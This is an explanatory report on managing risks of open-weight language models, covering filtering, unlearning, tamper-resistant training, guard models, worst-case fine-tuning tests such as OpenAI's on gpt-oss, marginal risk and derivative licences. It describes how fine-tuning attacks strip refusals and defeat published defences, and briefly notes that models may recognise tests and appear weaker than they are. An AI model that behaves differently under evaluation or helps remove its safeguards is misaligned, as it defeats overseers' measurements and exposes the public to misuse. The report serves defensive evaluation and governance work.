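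Even so, filtering has the best record of any current method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) calls it one of the most durable defences available. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, so it comes partly from a developer with releases to defend. It warns that researchers do not yet know which training documents produce which abilities, and advises against relying on filtering alone.

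Its summary of the evidence is a little too favourable, though. One of the three studies it cites for resistance to fine-tuning filtered generally harmful text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of a model from that study and found that these versions had no consistent advantage over unfiltered models.

### Unlearning

Developers have to filter data before pre-training, so one that discovers a problem in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning is meant to avoid this by removing knowledge from a trained model. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other text. The developer then trains the model further to disrupt its response to the forget set, often by pushing its internal activations towards random values, while keeping its response to the retain set steady.

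Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied one leading method, RMU, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Its accuracy on a test of weapons-related biology initially fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give, and it lost less than two points on general knowledge. But after fine-tuning attacks, its biology score averaged 64.9%.

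When fine-tuning restores knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, most of the evidence suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, not that the attacker retaught it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers undid leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the training must have uncovered what was already there. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning also shares the main weakness of filtering, because a capable model can use forgotten facts again as soon as someone puts them in the prompt.

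### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and teach the model to resist them. Tamirisa and colleagues call their version Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round, they fine-tune a temporary copy as an attacker would, measure how badly the safeguard has failed in that copy, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack will do less damage. A second adjustment in the same round preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

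The objective is to keep the safeguard's loss low after a simulated attack while preserving ordinary ability. As a formula, the developer looks for the weights θ that give the smallest value of

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy. L_retain is high when the unattacked model has become worse at ordinary text or its internal activations on that text have drifted from their original values. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

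An exact correction would require tracing how every original weight influenced every step of the attack, which may not be feasible, so the team used an approximation. They wrote the attacked weights as θ + δ, where θ is the original weights and δ is the change made by the attack. They treated δ as fixed, worked out which correction would help at θ + δ, and applied it to θ.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's training error. When the team did this, the model learned to produce very large errors in the attack's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. The team got better results by rewarding entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is highest when the model spreads its probability p evenly over all possible next tokens v. With L_TR = −H, the attacked copy eventually stayed uncertain about the dangerous subject throughout the simulated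 attack.

The team tested the finished models with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. Most ran for 500 steps, compared with 64 for the attacks used in training.

| Subject | Accuracy on dangerous subject, no defence | Unlearning (RMU): before → after attacks | TAR: before → after attacks | General knowledge: no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
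| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

By these figures, TAR kept accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge close to random guessing, while unlearning alone did not. But it also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 10.6 points on average, a loss few companies would accept in a competitive product.

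TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version of Llama 3, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any tampering. Most altered models have lost their refusals, so of TAR's results, this one would matter most on a site like Hugging Face.

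Tamirisa and colleagues report that protection varied against LoRA-style attacks and against some training settings unlike those used to train the safeguard. They could patch particular weaknesses, and they added new attacks to their tests when they found ones that broke earlier versions. But developers can only train against attacks they have thought of. Tamirisa and colleagues also excluded attackers willing to use a significant share of the original pre-training compute, who could train an unprotected model of their own.

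### Guard models and other additions

A guard model is a separate model that checks each request, each answer or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A base developer can publish one alongside the main weights, as Alibaba's Qwen team has done with Qwen3Guard. The guard doesn't change the main model, so anyone running the weights can leave it out, as someone planning an attack would.

Guards are still worth publishing for everyone else. Tse and colleagues expect them to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give derivative developers a starting point for their own safety systems. They should particularly help a company that unknowingly weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, because training the main model does not change the guard's weights. A guard works only if the company installs it, which the base developer can recommend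 or try to require but cannot enforce through the software.

Some more ambitious ideas would let the developer withhold part of the model. In one, the developer pre-trains the model so that selected abilities end up in separate modules, then releases it without those modules. In another, the developer encrypts the weights so that users need authorised decryption to run or change them. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated the modular approach only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the encrypted one on a frontier model. Encryption would make the weights less open, since users could no longer run and change them freely.

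### How to test durability

A safeguard survives fine-tuning only if it withstands every attack someone might try, but a test covers only a few. If ten attacks fail and an eleventh works, the safeguard has failed, and its good average across the eleven is of little use.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two published defences, TAR and representation noising, and showed how easily a test can mislead. Representation noising pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

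For representation noising, the retest used the same released model, code, data and training settings, except that the researchers let the order of the training examples vary at random, which the original code had prevented. They ran the attack five times. For both defences, trying different random orders was enough to make some attacks succeed.

Repetition matters because an attacker can keep whichever copy turns out best. If a single run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

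1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack run has a 20% chance of success, one run will probably fail, but ten independent runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. A developer that reports a single failed attack may have tested a safeguard that the next attempt would break.

Other small changes also reversed conclusions. The defences became much weaker when the team used a different implementation of the same attack, altered its training settings slightly, or changed the standard wording around the test questions. A competent attacker could easily make any of these changes. The original tests had, in effect, measured the defences under one specific setup.

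The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. A later version, which cites their retest, makes the narrower and more believable claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps in up to 26 attacks.

The choice of score can also mislead. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on a standard test of weapons-related knowledge was sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost a given kind of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of one such test, so a model can beat random guessing without knowing the subject. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have stopped following instructions or become worse at everything.

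*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing safeguards only against fine-tuning gives an incomplete picture, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Tse and colleagues want tests to include weight editing, compression, merging and distillation too, and say that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail at least part of this broader testing.

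Qi and colleagues propose rating model safeguards much as certifiers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, though it doesn't mean the safe is unbreakable. A rating for a model would need to specify the attacks, the number of attempts, the data and compute allowed, and how much of its ordinary ability the model had to keep after the attack.

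### Defences under stronger attacks

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, comes closest to this standard because it specifies the attacks and limits how much ordinary ability a model may lose. Most defences made almost no difference to the harmfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1.

The team first attacked five defended versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, using weights published by the defences' developers. The best results came from TAR and CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it, so CRL may help honest developers of derivative models. Under malicious attacks, harmfulness with CRL averaged 0.85, the same as for the undefended model.

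TAR lowered the worst score under any attack by 0.12, but even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that roughly 27-point loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues reported a much smaller loss of 10.6 points on a different test.

The team then applied seven defences itself to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the default settings from the original papers. With four of the defences, the average attack score on both chat models stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average. Two others reduced the Llama models' general test scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and malicious attacks on those models still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average attack score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

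The defences did better against weaker attackers. When the team limited the attack to a short run with few harmful examples and tuned the defences against it, a method called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the pre-trained Llama 3, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version they tried, tuned or untuned, scored at least 0.82. The original papers were not necessarily wrong, since several of these defences were designed with weaker attackers in mind, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose how strong an attack to run.

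TamperBench covers only defences meant to preserve refusals, so its results are not evidence against filtering pre-training data. The results are consistent with Qi and colleagues' findings from two years earlier, even though Hossain and colleagues used more models, more attacks and an explicit limit on lost ability. Researchers have also continued to break newer defences, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports.

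### What a base developer can claim

A base developer whose tests show that its model refuses harmful requests can claim this only for the model as released, not for its derivatives. No published method has been shown to preserve refusals against a determined attacker, and even a careful derivative developer may weaken them unintentionally.

If the developer filtered its pre-training data, it can claim more, but only about the subject it filtered. It might state what it removed, how the model scored on that subject compared with an unfiltered one, and how many steps and tokens of fine-tuning the model withstood, and on what kind of text. It should add that the result does not cover users who supply the missing information themselves. Others could check a claim such as "We removed most virology papers, and the model scored near chance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning", but it would not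 establish that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. For models much larger than 6.9 billion parameters, the developer would need to run the test itself instead of citing *Deep Ignorance*.

A developer that uses unlearning or tamper-resistant training can honestly claim that the safeguard made the tested attacks harder, if it states by how much and how much ordinary ability the model lost. It should be reluctant to say that a model has "forgotten" something when fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples might bring it back. With a guard model, the developer can report how many harmful requests the guard catches when people choose to run it.

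Outside testers should be able to repeat all these measurements, using attacks the developer did not choose. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for an open-weight model than for one behind a controlled API, and that developers should say so when they report them. Developers deciding whether to release a model would be safer to assume that someone will remove its refusals, and to ask what the model could do without them.

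## Testing a worst-case derivative before release

A base developer can find out what its model could do without refusals by making the dangerous derivative itself. It fine-tunes a private copy as a capable adversary would, measures what the copy can do, and then decides whether to publish the original weights. The test has to come before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to account for later modifications in their testing.

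Developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight release by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can also remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. A developer should therefore test against the strongest attacker it can realistically expect rather than a typical one.

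In symbols, the developer wants to know

C* = max C(a(θ)), over every modification a that an attacker could afford

where θ is the model's weights, a(θ) is the weights after the modification, and C is a score for dangerous ability. No developer can try every modification, so the highest score it finds will be at most C*. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks as giving a tighter upper bound on the worst case, but strictly they give a lower one.

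### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters. They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than those who removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200.

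The team removed the model's refusals with further reinforcement learning, which brought the refusal rate close to 0% without much loss of general ability. It also tried to make the model better at dangerous work by training one version to search the web and on specialist biology material, and another on hacking challenges. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework for severe risks, because it thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to make much difference there.

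The researchers compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its framework's High level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A derivative weaker than o3 would presumably fall below that level too.

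The table compares the study's biology results with human experts' scores. The expert score for the first task comes from the study, and the others come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, and level with the other open models |
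| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, and level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts, and slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts, and above the other open models |

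The first row shows why refusal rates are a poor guide. The released model scored about zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, but it beat the experts once it stopped refusing.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on everything else. In OpenAI's model card, which used the final release version, o3 led on practical know-how too, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A gap that small could easily be noise. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model's average score on these was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1's.

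The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed the other open models, but rarely by much. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the others or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. This somewhat strengthens their conclusion that the release would add little to what open models could already do in biology.

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level competition problems, the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without help. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Web searches helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too early. These are general weaknesses of agents, so a later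 base model could be much better at hacking simply because it is a better agent.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. This was more outside scrutiny than most releases get, but the reviewers worked from a draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour discussion. OpenAI ran the attacks, set the threshold and made the release decision itself.

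OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek R1. Then, while the work was still under way, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss would now add less to what open models could already do, although gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

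### Marginal risk and the chain of releases

That second question was about marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The result can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that by January 2025 experts broadly agreed that this was the right way to judge the risks of openness. It stops a developer from treating a model as dangerous merely because it can repeat what is in a textbook.

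The choice of comparison model matters because a closed model is less risky than an open one with the same score, since its developer keeps control of it. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. A model like this could give many more people an existing ability without outscoring other models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could matter, but they didn't measure it.

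A more serious problem appears when developers apply the test one after another. Suppose each developer accepts a release that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model on some dangerous task. Ten releases in a row could pass and together raise the score by 30 points, because each one becomes the baseline for the next. If C₀ is the starting score and Cₙ the score after n releases,

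(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) = Cₙ − C₀

The total can be large even when every term on the left is small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. Bengio and colleagues note that small increases can add up.

Open models have become better at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A year earlier, neither gpt-oss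 nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. The simulations were different, so the comparison is rough, but it very likely reflects an important improvement.

Earlier releases can also help produce later ones. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its Inkling model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Kimi K2.5 therefore contributed to Inkling's abilities and was also one of the existing models that made Inkling's marginal risk look small.

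An absolute limit would stop the accumulation, but withholding a model prevents very little harm if an equally dangerous one is already public. This is why marginal risk is useful for judging a single release. As the only rule for a whole industry, however, it would never require anyone to stop. Developers could at least compare each new model with the models available on a fixed date as well as with its latest rival, which would show the total increase in risk.

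### What the test can miss

A worst-case test uses the attack methods available at the time, but the weights stay public for years. Someone could fine-tune gpt-oss in 2028 with techniques that nobody had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which gives their result some margin, but other developers and well-funded states may catch up.

Better tools could also raise performance above the level the team measured. The team gave its models a basic web browser or a command line. It cites research in which more elaborate software that tracks progress and assigns subtasks to other agents improved results at hacking. A user can add this software later without changing the weights.

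A larger budget could buy better training data. The team's collection was fairly small, and its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also did no further pre-training, which might have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. A larger budget could also pay for more attempts. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to reach a 75% success rate on the professional hacking challenges. An attacker privately searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many failures against a live system would probably be detected.

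Attackers can also combine models. They might ask a closed model only the innocent-looking parts of a harmful question and have an open model answer the rest. OpenAI noted that gpt-oss was less useful in a laboratory because it handled only text, but a user could pair it with another model that reads images.

The scores are uncertain. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error several points wide. Tse and colleagues add that newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could make a model look weaker than it is.

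The test is still useful. It found abilities that refusal tests would have missed, and a developer that knows the test's limits can leave a margin below the danger level. The developer can also repeat the test after release as methods improve. If the new results showed a danger, it couldn't withdraw the old model, but it could warn defenders and take more care with the next one.

### The choices after the test

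Tse and colleagues base the release decision on the risk that remains. If that risk is acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, the developer can publish the weights in full. If it is tolerable only with extra measures, they recommend a staged or restricted release. If the model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome they consider unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release.

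In a staged release, more people get access over time. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests starting with hosted access for a limited group, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence still supports it. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate stage. Early stages give defenders time to find and patch the flaws the model would expose.

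Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, vetted security partners tested the model first, access then widened, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot moved much faster with Kimi K3, opening access on 16 July 2026 and planning to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, which left four days to act on them before that date. Staging helps only if there is enough time to learn from the tests and the developer is willing to stop the release.

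A developer might instead give the weights only to approved researchers or companies. This preserves some outside scrutiny. However, licence terms can forbid sharing but can't physically prevent it, and the restriction fails as soon as one recipient leaks a copy.

Another option is to publish a smaller model, or one trained without the most dangerous material, and keep the stronger one private. The published model still needs its own worst-case test to check whether the precaution worked. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections used to train gpt-oss, but its tests showed no visible effect. The model's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

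Finally, the developer can withhold the weights, at least for now. This deprives defenders of a model they could use. Hugging Face's staff, for example, turned to an open model during the July attack. But the developer can still release the weights later, and Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the level of openness on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. Tse and colleagues tie the amount of testing partly to how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well below them. This could repeat the problem with marginal risk, because the best closed models keep improving. A model months behind them, as GLM-5.3 was at hacking, can still be dangerous.

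### Which releases of 2026 had such a test

Fine-tuning a model for a test takes a lot of computation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a particular challenge for anyone trying to evaluate thousands of models, but it is unlikely to stop a large developer from testing one model of its own. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, a small part of what a leading system costs to develop.

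Thinking Machines reported a worst-case test for Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026, and for the smaller Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines says these versions remained comparable to existing open models and provided no new help with dangerous tasks. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

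As Thinking Machines describes it, this was a weaker test than OpenAI's. The company trained the models to stop refusing, but doesn't say that it also trained them to become better at dangerous work. In OpenAI's study, web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in biology, so a test that only removes refusals could miss much of the risk. Thinking Machines also gives no scores, so its conclusion is hard to check. The software developer Simon Willison found little more in the documents published with the model, and in *Inkling* (2026) he called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. To its credit, Thinking Machines held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing that model.

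The independent government test of Kimi K3 gave detailed figures, but it measured the hosted model rather than a fine-tuned derivative. The difference matters less for hacking than it would for biology, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But nobody in that test had trained the model to attack better. K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models succeeded in 20 on average, so it was well short of the frontier. Moonshot later published the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

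Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. They mention safety evaluations when describing Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, but don't say whether these covered a fine-tuned version. Z.AI helped write the recommendation, so it would be a natural company to publish such a test.

Other developers have reported extensive tests of their models' behaviour as released. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of six open models, describes 88 conversational safety tasks and 311 for agents. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures are useful to a company that plans to run Beam unchanged, but they are little use for assessing a derivative without refusals. Beam's developers also tested its abilities in biological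 and chemical weapons and in hacking. Those tests would be more informative if the developers removed the refusals first.

More developers than the two named here may have tested a worst-case derivative. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's own technical report on Kimi K3 have not been checked.

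## Requirements a base developer can place on derivative developers

A base developer can attach conditions to the weights it publishes, though it cannot control what people do with them. Section 22603(d)(2) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its version of 16 April, would have obliged base developers to "provide reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models". These requirements were meant to stop anyone from using a derivative model to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

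### What counts as reasonable

A clause in SB 1047 would have required base developers to set reasonable requirements for derivative developers before releasing a covered model, the bill's term for a model large enough to fall under it. Base developers would have been exempt if they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, taking later modifications into account. The bill did not define "reasonable" or list any requirements. The clause did not require base developers to check whether anyone followed their requirements, and it set no penalty for derivative developers who ignored them.

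Even so, a strict licence alone would not have satisfied the bill, because neighbouring clauses required the base developer to implement safeguards against dangerous derivatives and to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill also left unclear who had to receive the requirements. It counted any copy of a model, or any combination of a model with other software, as a derivative model, but its definition of "developer" did not include end users or application developers who use other people's models. A company that built a chatbot on an unmodified covered model would have made a derivative model without clearly being its developer.

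Other parts of the bill suggest that a requirement is reasonable if derivative developers can carry it out, the burden is proportionate to the risk, the wording is clear, and someone can check compliance. The bill required security measures appropriate to the risk, and developers had to make harms traceable only as far as was reasonably possible. Each developer's written safety protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed it.

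*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar standard from earlier research on use restrictions, with the added condition that society should broadly agree that the forbidden conduct is wrong. This condition is useful because a private company could otherwise impose its own preferences on everyone who builds on its model.

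### The candidates

The most familiar requirement is a list of prohibited uses. It binds everyone who accepts the terms but burdens only those who want to do something on the list. The prohibitions can be clear, such as a ban on designing biological weapons, or vague, such as a ban on "harmful" uses. The base developer can't see private use, so it would usually learn of a breach from the police, a journalist or a victim, after the harm. A licence won't deter someone planning mass murder. It matters more to companies, which have assets and reputations to lose, and to hosting sites, which can cite the list when they remove a model.

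To reach later users, the base developer can require everyone who redistributes the model or a derivative to attach the same terms. Anyone can spot a breach on a public site by comparing the derivative's licence with the original's. But in practice the terms soon disappear. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face and found that evidence of use restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps of derivation. The share remaining after g steps is therefore roughly

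2^(−g/1.31)

or 59% after one step and 20% after three. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of the descendants lacked enough public evidence for anyone to determine what restrictions applied. The audit measured missing paperwork, not misuse, and a restriction may still apply when a model's page omits it. However, people are unlikely to follow a term they can't find. Passing on the terms is a cheap and clear requirement, and a hosting site could check it automatically.

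Requiring derivative developers to keep every safeguard would be harder to justify. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and security researchers sometimes need a model that refuses less. A more reasonable rule would apply only to people who publish a derivative or offer it to others. They would have to keep the safeguards against a short list of severe harms or add equivalent ones, such as a guard model.

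A licence that requires a derivative's safeguards to be "equivalent" to the base model's would need to define that numerically. For example, it could require the derivative's refusal rate on a named test to be no more than five percentage points below the base model's. Anyone could then check a published derivative by running the test on both models. Outsiders could not check private derivatives, and a derivative that passed could still lose its refusals if someone fine-tuned it again.

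A licence could also require new safety tests after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release. This would be excessive as a licence term for everyone, because few individuals could test for dangerous knowledge. A base developer could supply a short automated test for everyone who publishes a derivative, and require more testing only from those who train on subjects such as biology or hacking. If the licence required derivative developers to publish their results, a missing test would be obvious, but someone would have to repeat the test to expose a false result.

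Documenting changes is less demanding, and most developers already publish some documentation. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, a document describing the model, and 75.2% included safety-specific fields. But many safety sections gave general warnings without explaining what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. More popular models were no better documented, since downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered.

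A useful requirement would specify what derivative developers must report. Chae and colleagues propose a template that covers which other models and synthetic data shaped the model, how its developer did the safety training, and how it behaved under realistic misuse. A derivative developer could report what kind of data it added, how much compute it used, and the safety results before and after fine-tuning. The requirement would bind anyone who publishes a derivative. Readers would struggle to spot false entries, although they would notice an empty field immediately.

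Naming the base model is easier still. It lets users know which warnings apply to their copy and helps investigators trace a harmful model to its source, though it doesn't prevent harm directly. The requirement applies to anyone who publishes a derivative. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for inferring a model's parent from its weights, as well as watermarks that can identify a modified copy, but people can defeat both with some effort. Comparing weights also would not reveal that one model was distilled from another.

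Incident reporting suits derivative developers who host their models better than those who only publish weights. The April bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state regulator, and a licence could require a similar report to the base developer. A company that hosts a derivative can see some of the misuse and could comply. A person who only publishes weights can see no more of their later use than the base developer can, so could promise only to pass on what they happened to learn. A breach would be discovered only if the incident became known some other way and investigators found that the derivative developer had already known of it. The burden is small, though, and even a few reports would be useful.

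The last possible requirement is an identity check before download. It applies to the first recipient, and the hosting site's records would show whether the check took place. But that person can pass the file to someone whose identity nobody has checked. Identity checks can be difficult even for closed models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Identity checks make sense when a developer gives weights to a few vetted researchers who agree not to share them. When anyone may redistribute the weights, the checks mostly burden people who had no plans to cause harm.

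### What current licences require

Existing licences include the requirements that are easier to meet and mostly leave out the more demanding ones. The table below compares five licences. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes Meta's terms for that family, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes Google's for Gemma 2, whose weights are not under the permissive licence that covers Gemma's code. The research project BigScience published OpenRAIL-M in 2022. It is a "responsible AI" licence, a type that permits broad use except for listed purposes. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the shorter MIT licence, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

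| Clause | Llama 4 | Gemma 2 | OpenRAIL-M | gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | GLM-5.2 (MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Yes, in a use policy that forms part of the terms | Yes, in a use policy that forms part of the terms | Yes, in the licence itself | None in the licence | None |
| What a distributor must pass on | The whole agreement | The agreement and its use restrictions | The licence and its use restrictions | The licence text and notices | The licence text and copyright notice |
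| Marking modified files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naming the base model | "Built with Llama", and a name that begins with "Llama" | No rule on the derivative's name | No rule on the derivative's name | No rule on the derivative's name | No rule on the derivative's name |
| Limit on large companies | Separate licence needed above 700 million monthly users | None | None | None | None |

Meta's use policy for Llama 4 forbids intentionally removing safety measures, and Google's policy for Gemma forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters. Neither policy sets a safety standard that a derivative must meet, so a company that accidentally weakened its model's refusals would probably not be in breach. None of the five licences requires a derivative developer to repeat safety tests or report incidents.

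The most detailed clauses in Meta's licence protect its business more than the public. The naming rule applies even to someone who only trains a new model on Llama's outputs. The limit of 700 million monthly users affects only a handful of companies. Meta also withheld rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies in the European Union, though they may use products that contain the models. None of these terms would do much to prevent a critical harm, although the naming rule makes derivatives easier to trace.

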